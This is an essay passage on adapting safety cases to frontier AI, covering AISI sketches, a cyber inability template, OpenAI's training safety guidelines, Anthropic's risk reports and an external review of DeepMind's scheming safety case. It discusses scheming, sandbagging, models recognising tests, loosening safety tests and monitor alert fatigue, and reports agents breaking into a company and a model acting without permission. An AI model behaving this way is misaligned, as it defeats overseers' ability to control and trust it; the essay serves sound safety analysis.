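In 2024 researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cited Habli and his colleagues on how little evidence supported the method, and Leveson among the critics who thought that safety cases gave a false sense of assurance. It recommended the method anyway, partly because AI was changing too quickly for fixed rules. A developer writing a safety case can choose the tests and safeguards that suit a particular model, as long as it explains why they are enough. Britain moved away from detailed workplace rules in the 1970s for similar reasons.

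### How the MOD's definition reached AI

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a series of "safety case sketches" for models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI quoted Defence Standard 00-56's full definition of a safety case, including "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", so AI researchers inherited the wording that Haddon-Cave had tried to replace. Buhl and colleagues cited the same standard but wrote "safe enough" instead of "safe" and left out the three adjectives.

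In their scheme, the developer writes the case, somebody inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, for example, whether to release the model. All three start by assuming that the model is unsafe.

In connection with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring and limiting risk. Four had done so by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote. A framework might commit a company to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any that score above a set threshold. A safety case would have to argue that a particular model is safe enough below that threshold, so it would also have to justify the threshold. A company that set the threshold too high could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model.

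AISI noted that two developers' frameworks provided for such arguments. Google DeepMind's framework included a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that tries to break the safeguards). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included "affirmative cases" for its more capable future models.

AISI did not think that anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because the methods for supervising such models were unproven and researchers disagreed about whether the models would try to subvert that supervision. It wrote sketches anyway because writing down an argument in advance shows which experiments are missing. AISI also warned that a red team's failure to break a safeguard proves little unless the developer can show that the team was capable and had good reason to try. Haddon-Cave's risk case lacked this kind of claim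 that the search for hazards was thorough.

### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks, meaning an argument that a model could not do the harm even without safeguards. A developer can also argue that existing safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model could do it but consistently behaves well. The paper uses inability because it is the simplest of the three arguments and developers were already relying on it, often without saying so.

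The argument starts with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so the developer picks proxy tasks that require the same skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden code. The developer can run the model on these exercises automatically, with or without human oversight, or measure how much it helps people who use it. The results should show that the model does not raise the attacker to the next level of skill.

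The table follows one invented result up to the top of the argument.

| Level | Claim | What else must be true to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Novices using the model solved 12 of 50 exercises, and apprentices without it solved 30 | The testers got the best performance out of the model |
| Proxy task | The model does not make a novice as good as an apprentice at these exercises | The exercises resemble real attacks closely enough |
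| Risk model | The model does not let a novice attack critical infrastructure as an apprentice could | The developer has examined every other risk model that matters, and would notice new kinds of attack |
| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate cases cover biological weapons, loss of control and the rest, and the total risk is acceptable |

The two scores are the only measurements in the table. The entries in the right-hand column are all judgements, and Goemans and colleagues want the developer to write each one beside the main argument as a "side-claim" and support it. They also want a record of "defeaters", the ways in which a step could fail. Test reports usually omit all of this. A risk case in Haddon-Cave's sense would not need the last side-claim, that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

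To limit the work, the developer examines the easiest attacks and assumes that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for people, who mostly learn simple skills first, but it looks especially fragile for AI. A model's abilities are less even, and it could fail a beginner's exercise yet find an obscure flaw that an expert had missed.

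For attacks unlike any seen before, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case and responding. The developer has to notice such an attack early enough to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot withdraw a model it has published for anyone to copy.

The template also leaves open how much risk is too much. Buhl and colleagues had put a figure in their own illustration, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues, who included Buhl, refused to use a number because nobody could reliably check a model against it. They were right about that. If such events happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

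*e*^(−λ*T*)

If disasters occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about 3/λ. With experience alone, it would therefore take some 30 million years without a disaster to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below a limit of one in 10 million a year. Test scores do not help much, since no agreed method converts a score on 50 exercises into a yearly chance of mass deaths. But without a number, two honest reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk is "unacceptable".

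Buhl and colleagues gave their illustrative safety case an expiry condition. The case allowed for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer had to write a new case. The MOD's rules on reviewing aircraft safety cases have the same purpose, but AI developers would have to apply theirs much more often.

The inability argument soon stopped working for the most capable systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI can no longer plausibly argue that its agents are unable to carry out cyberattacks. Arguing that a model is trustworthy is no easier. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and went ahead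 with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

The 2024 work also focused on the decision to release a model. In another of OpenAI's incidents, an agent that was still in training reached a public chatbot, long before any release decision.

### What developers write now

The most familiar document is the system card, the safety report that a company writes and publishes when it releases a new model. It describes the tests that staff ran, the results and the safeguards. At OpenAI, one employee, David Robinson, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates each model and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the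 board.

A system card has most of the evidence that a safety case would need, but it tends to leave the argument implicit. A reader may learn that a model scored below a threshold without learning why a model below it is safe. Goemans and colleagues set out to fill this gap. Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the reports, resigned because he thought the company was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

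Frameworks now also serve a legal purpose. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers the company's released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. Because it is a plan for many models, it contains no argument that any particular one is safe.

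OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

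The fullest account of how OpenAI's training safety guidelines would work is a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can stop the training run. The senior leaders responsible for the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports.

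The written dissent may be the most valuable of these steps. QinetiQ could sign off the Nimrod reports without reading them because it only had to give its approval. A reviewer who must write objections and make their own estimate will find it much harder to skip the reading. However, the dissenter works for the same company and may share its belief that the run is safe.

Under the guidelines, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system by its deadline. This is a better safeguard than an open entry in a hazard log, which would not stop the run. Its value still depends on whether staff investigate alerts before acknowledging them. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, which miss very little but usually raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million records of agent activity show real misbehaviour, and that the monitor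 catches 99 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless records. Staff would receive about 1,100 alerts, of which only one in 11 would be real. A tired engineer on call could easily get used to clearing them without checking.

It is not clear how long these documents will be, since press accounts of the guidelines mention no limit. OpenAI wants to keep unalterable records of everything its agents do in training, which would produce far more evidence than anyone could read. As with an aircraft safety case, the three senior reviewers would be approving a summary, and their decision would depend heavily on what the summary left out.

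OpenAI seems to have used the term "safety case" for different things within a few months. In late September it proposed that outside auditors review safety cases covering training, testing and both internal and external deployment, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The guidelines that followed a few days later covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Seven weeks after that, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, and said that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. Either OpenAI had made fast progress towards its goal or it had started using the term more loosely.

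OpenAI evidently has some safety case documents. In November it chose four outside organisations to assess its work and agreed to give one of them, Transluce, its "safety case documentation" on a set of tests, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Researchers complained that the four had much less access than OpenAI had promised, WXPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

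### What the name "risk report" changes

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, is built around documents called Risk Reports. The similarity to Haddon-Cave's "risk case" may be accidental, but it raises the question he cared about, whether putting "risk" rather than "safety" in a document's name changes what people claim in it.

Anthropic had already required something close to a risk case, under the more optimistic name "affirmative case". *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes this earlier requirement in the company's policy, which concerned models that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" and explain how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels". The case went risk by risk and did not claim that the model was safe. However, it required only that risks be acceptable, whereas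 Haddon-Cave required them to be ALARP, so a company could stop once a risk was acceptable even if a cheap measure would reduce it further. OpenAI likewise kept the name "safety case" but defined it as an argument "about risk". These examples make the MOD's view in 2009, that it could achieve Haddon-Cave's intent without changing the name, look more reasonable.

In the term "risk report", the word "report" probably matters more than "risk". A risk report can be complete even if it concludes that the risk is high, whereas a safety case with that conclusion has failed. This should make it easier for authors to be candid, as McDermid and Kelly wanted when they asked them to show where controls fell short. The disadvantage is that a company can truthfully report a high risk and go ahead anyway, because a report doesn't commit it to having done enough.

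A risk case would commit the company to more in principle, but the ALARP test might make little difference to a frontier model. Suppose a model is estimated to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths over the next year, and another month of safety work before release would halve that chance. If each death averted is valued at £2 million, the month is worth £1 million, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the company would have to spend up to £3 million on it. If lost sales count as a cost, a month's delay to a leading model would cost far more. The risk would then count as ALARP, although few people would think a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths was tolerable.

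Calling a document a safety case or a risk report does not determine whether a developer has to stop. The latest proposal from OpenAI's leaders would tie the document to a decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards under which companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. A report that only described the risk would not meet such a standard, because its author would also have to conclude that the safeguards were adequate.

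They left open who would enforce the limits, which they would set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so an outside reviewer could not confirm that a model was still below the level at which the company had to make its case.

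## The six principles applied to frontier AI safety arguments

John McDermid, who had advised Haddon-Cave's review, was among the York researchers who extended safety cases to AI in 2025. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the Nimrod as a warning that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise when an organisation adopts the paperwork without the thinking behind it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper's main criticism is that work on frontier AI studies what a model can do by itself and neglects the setting where people will use it, such as a hospital, vehicle or office.

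One of their examples concerns software that learned by trial and error to recommend doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Large, sudden changes in dose can seriously harm these patients. The software recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for the doctors who had treated the same patients. When the researchers changed the training to penalise them, the software's share fell to 8 per cent. The researchers could look for this problem only because somebody knew which behaviour was dangerous to patients.

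Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in any setting. A developer should therefore look for these abilities before anyone has chosen a use for the model, but should judge whether the model is safe only after a use has been chosen.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more critical in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their use in the nuclear and aviation industries, which is a good reason only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name. Feakins and colleagues found that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release and argue, in effect, that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers call an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and bird-strike testing is only one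 step. A developer who begins the safety argument at release could produce what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require documentation before training continues would address part of this criticism. The appeal to older industries is also limited because Habli himself judged in 2020 that the evidence for safety cases in those industries was poor.

In the same paper, Feakins and colleagues object to a 2024 suggestion by Joshua Clymer and colleagues that reviewers look at "risk cases" alongside safety cases, an idea the International AI Safety Report repeated. They argue that the MOD rejected risk cases and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. They are right about his intention, but the MOD mainly rejected the name, and its duty holders now sign something close to a risk case every year.

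### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is working. Based on tests on stand-in tasks, it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The top claim in its diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

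*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) appeared the following April. Six reviewers, some of them new to safety cases, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. It requires an argument to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

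Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then checked the logic, modelled the system, worked out routes to harm and weighed the evidence. In three "counter-cases", it also argued that DeepMind had relied too much on tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the product alone. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

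| What the reviewers needed to know | What DeepMind's paper gave them | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision the case supported | No clear answer, although the model's public documentation cited the case | Judged it as support for a decision to deploy |
| What "severe harm" meant | Examples, but no threshold | Assumed losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
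| What the system was | Tests of the model, with little about the system around it | Drew a system of 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers |
| Who would use it | "Internal deployment" | Considered that this might mean all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Which hazards DeepMind had found | Three threat models in prose, without a hazard log | Worked out their own routes to harm |
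| How long the case would last | Immediate successors within four months | Asked for measurable limits and events that would end it |

The most damaging criticism is of the premise that harm requires top human-level stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which required no stealth. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a sufficient counterexample by itself.

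They also found routes to harm that need little or no stealth. A model that helps write its developer's software could slightly loosen a safety test, and a more capable successor could then pass it. Staff could also hand over more and more work to the model until nobody understood it, which would be dangerous even if the model behaved perfectly.

The premise that a model needs both stealth and awareness to do severe harm matters more than the tests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests missed the model's stealth and a 10 per cent chance that they missed its awareness. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 per cent. A single cause, such as the model deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging"), could produce both mistakes and push the figure towards 10 per cent. But if there is also a 20 per cent chance that a model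 could do severe harm without having both abilities, the argument has at least a 20 per cent chance of failing, however good the tests are.

The reviewers also assessed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its ability. If a capable model did this half the time, an incapable model would be at most twice as likely as a capable one to score poorly. A poor score should then raise a reader's confidence that the model is incapable from 80 per cent to no more than 89 per cent.

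The review is perhaps harsh to apply the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. DeepMind's framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish the tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind had also pointed out several weaknesses. It clarified the intended top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should set the limit on severe harm. That is reasonable, but a safety case still has to state the limit it uses.

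### Is the developer BAE or the RAF?

Whether AI developers satisfy the home-grown principle depends on which part of their business is considered. They write their own safety documents, but Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to take this work back from contractors such as BAE Systems. An AI developer resembles the armed forces in some parts of its business and a contractor in others.

A frontier AI developer resembles the RAF because it often runs its own model. Its staff use the model, read the logs, answer the alerts and can switch it off. Anthropic's first attempt at a safety case for misalignment supports the comparison. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by an Anthropic researcher, describes six months of work on a 60-page report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The team spent most of the later months finding out who would notice if the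 model did something odd, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would be paged. This meant talking to hundreds of people. They discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of their nine routes to catastrophe. An outside consultant with a copy of the model would probably not have found it.

The developer resembles BAE because it designed the product, wants to sell it and has reason to overlook its own mistakes. It may also know little about how customers use it. BAE's analysts mistakenly thought the Nimrod's duct was cold in flight, and the reviewers likewise learned little from DeepMind's tests about the model when connected to tools and memory. On this reading, the developer should supply the design evidence, as the MOD expects of an aircraft manufacturer, and the organisation using the model should argue that its use is safe.

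Both readings are partly right, so who should write the safety argument and who should challenge it depends on who runs the model. The division of roles below is an inference from the Nimrod Review and the MOD's later rules.

| Who runs the model | The developer's role | Who should write | Who should challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Manufacturer and operator | The developer, including the people who answer alerts | Outsiders with access to the unpublished evidence |
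| Customers, on the developer's computers | Manufacturer and part-operator | The developer for the model and its monitoring; a customer such as a hospital for its own use | Each should test what the other assumes, and a regulator should test both |
| Anyone who downloads the model | Manufacturer | The developer, for the uses it can foresee | Outsiders, before release, because nobody can recall the model |

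Internal use of a model is the most worrying case. On the Nimrod, BAE had a customer that could have read its reports and sent them back. A developer using its own model is both supplier and customer, so the only role left for an outsider is that of independent adviser, which QinetiQ performed so badly on the Nimrod. Company committees may not be enough, because their members can share the company's assumptions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes DeepMind's internal councils, which review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

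Anthropic used two sets of critics. A separate internal team checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR, a non-profit with no financial relationship to the company, received an unredacted version and could ask staff for information. Both disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. METR had to write its own review, which is a much better arrangement than QinetiQ's. However, this account comes from Anthropic, and the review came out months after the model.

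Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that outsiders would ideally write the whole risk report, working inside the company with an employee's access. He worries that asking researchers to argue for safety distorts their thinking, especially when the company would probably go ahead even without a good argument. He prefers a report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides. He accepts the main objection, that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

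Feakins and colleagues think his criticism describes safety cases done badly, because a proper one includes evidence of risk collected throughout development. But if a company will go ahead regardless, its staff have less reason to write a proper one. Greenblatt's remedy of having outsiders do the work also has a drawback. Anthropic learned about the file permissions by doing the work itself, and if outsiders did it, somebody inside would still have to understand the finding and fix the problem. A joint team with an outside editor might be the best compromise, since Greenblatt is unsure that outsiders would do much better than employees at the more careful companies.

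Barrett and colleagues recommend listing the organisation as the author instead of named employees, so that people feel freer to criticise the work. The MOD makes one named officer answerable for each aircraft. A company can do both by listing itself as the author and having one named executive accept the remaining risk. Without that executive, everyone involved can rely on others to take responsibility, as happened with the Nimrod.

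### What carries over

The knowledge of the people who run a system seems to matter as much for AI as it did at Kinloss. UK AISI gives the example of a team responding to a social media post that shows how to evade a model's safeguards. The team could check whether the safety case covers the method and decide whether the safeguards are still good enough, but only if the document is accessible and easy to search under pressure. The responders should also be able to correct the safety case, because they may be the first to learn that a safeguard doesn't work.

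The principle of concentrating on the largest hazards also applies to frontier AI, provided that teams rank hazards by what they could lead to. Anthropic's team organised its report around nine routes to catastrophe and had to keep revising the list. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the likely damage reaches billions of dollars. A loosened test threshold would cause no damage by itself, so a team that ranked hazards by immediate harm would put it near the bottom. Similarly, a team with the wrong probability could have ranked the dry bay below a slippery step.

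Safety documents have to stay current, and those for AI go out of date much sooner. DeepMind's case covered immediate successors for four months, so it had expired under its own terms about seven months before the review appeared. If a review takes three months, a case valid for four can be used for only one. The Nimrod's leaks increased slowly and nobody wanted more of them, but DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence its case relied on, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

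Faster review looks possible. Together, the reviewers' initial doubts already included many of the problems they later analysed in detail. A developer could therefore ask several outsiders to read a draft for a day or two before release and reserve longer study for the premises those readers doubted.

Haddon-Cave's criticism of the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" applies even more strongly to frontier AI. The reviewers say that high-hazard industries typically require evidence that failure probabilities are around one in a billion. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. A good record for one version is weak evidence that the next is safe, because the developer may have changed both the model and the software around it.

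Developers who want to avoid reassuring themselves need to look for evidence against their own claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which Barrett also co-wrote, includes this step in a checklist for developers. In its example, a developer loses some confidence in a method of drawing out hidden abilities because of a well-argued paper that hardly anyone has cited. None of the six SHAPED principles would have required the developer to read the little-cited paper.

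### Where the Nimrod is a poor guide

Engineers had known for decades that fuel and hot metal start fires. The Nimrod's analysts listed the hazard, which they could have found by looking in the bay. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. DeepMind's framework covered misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, but the reviewers pointed out that it omitted combinations, such as a human misusing a model that is itself scheming. A proportionate case can only divide effort among hazards that somebody has thought of, and a home-grown one depends on staff who may never have seen the system go wrong.

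The usual meaning of ALARP also breaks down when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, because a risk owner can go ahead once further reductions would cost far too much. But ALARP seems to make the difficulty worse, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion, and the risk owner must take every measure that lowers the chance at all, including never building the model.

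A finite value for the harm avoids this but makes the answer depend on a guess. Suppose that a month's delay costs £500 million and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. With a disproportion factor of 3 and £2 million for each death averted, the delay is required if the catastrophe would kill more than about 83 million people. If the true reduction is one in ten million, the threshold rises to about 830 million. No one can measure such a small reduction, so a company could honestly reach either answer.

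For aircraft, a separate limit on tolerable risk catches some of these mistakes, but AI has no agreed limit. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to keep its total chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 0.25 per cent over its lifetime. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about a 1 in 8,000 chance a year. Without an agreed limit, a reader of a risk case that said "ALARP and tolerable" would need to know what limit its author had used.

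Short documents are also riskier when the readers are outsiders, who may be unable to tell whether a brief account reflects thorough work or very little. Haddon-Cave wanted a brief case for officers and maintainers who could check it against the aircraft, but members of the public cannot walk into a data centre to check an AI developer's case. When Barrett and his colleagues found no hazard log or system model in DeepMind's paper, they could not tell whether DeepMind had never made them or had kept them private.

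The six principles suggest that a developer who withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain which part of the argument depends on it, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. This would keep the main document short without hiding what is missing, but it depends on the public trusting the reviewers. Greenblatt would also have the reviewers say publicly whether the developer had removed important evidence of risk.

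A long risk report can still leave out important risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy, puts the company's first Risk Report under that policy at 104 pages but finds some risks conspicuously absent. It asks for a section called "Risks Not Considered" that gives reasons for leaving each one out, in some cases in only a sentence or two.
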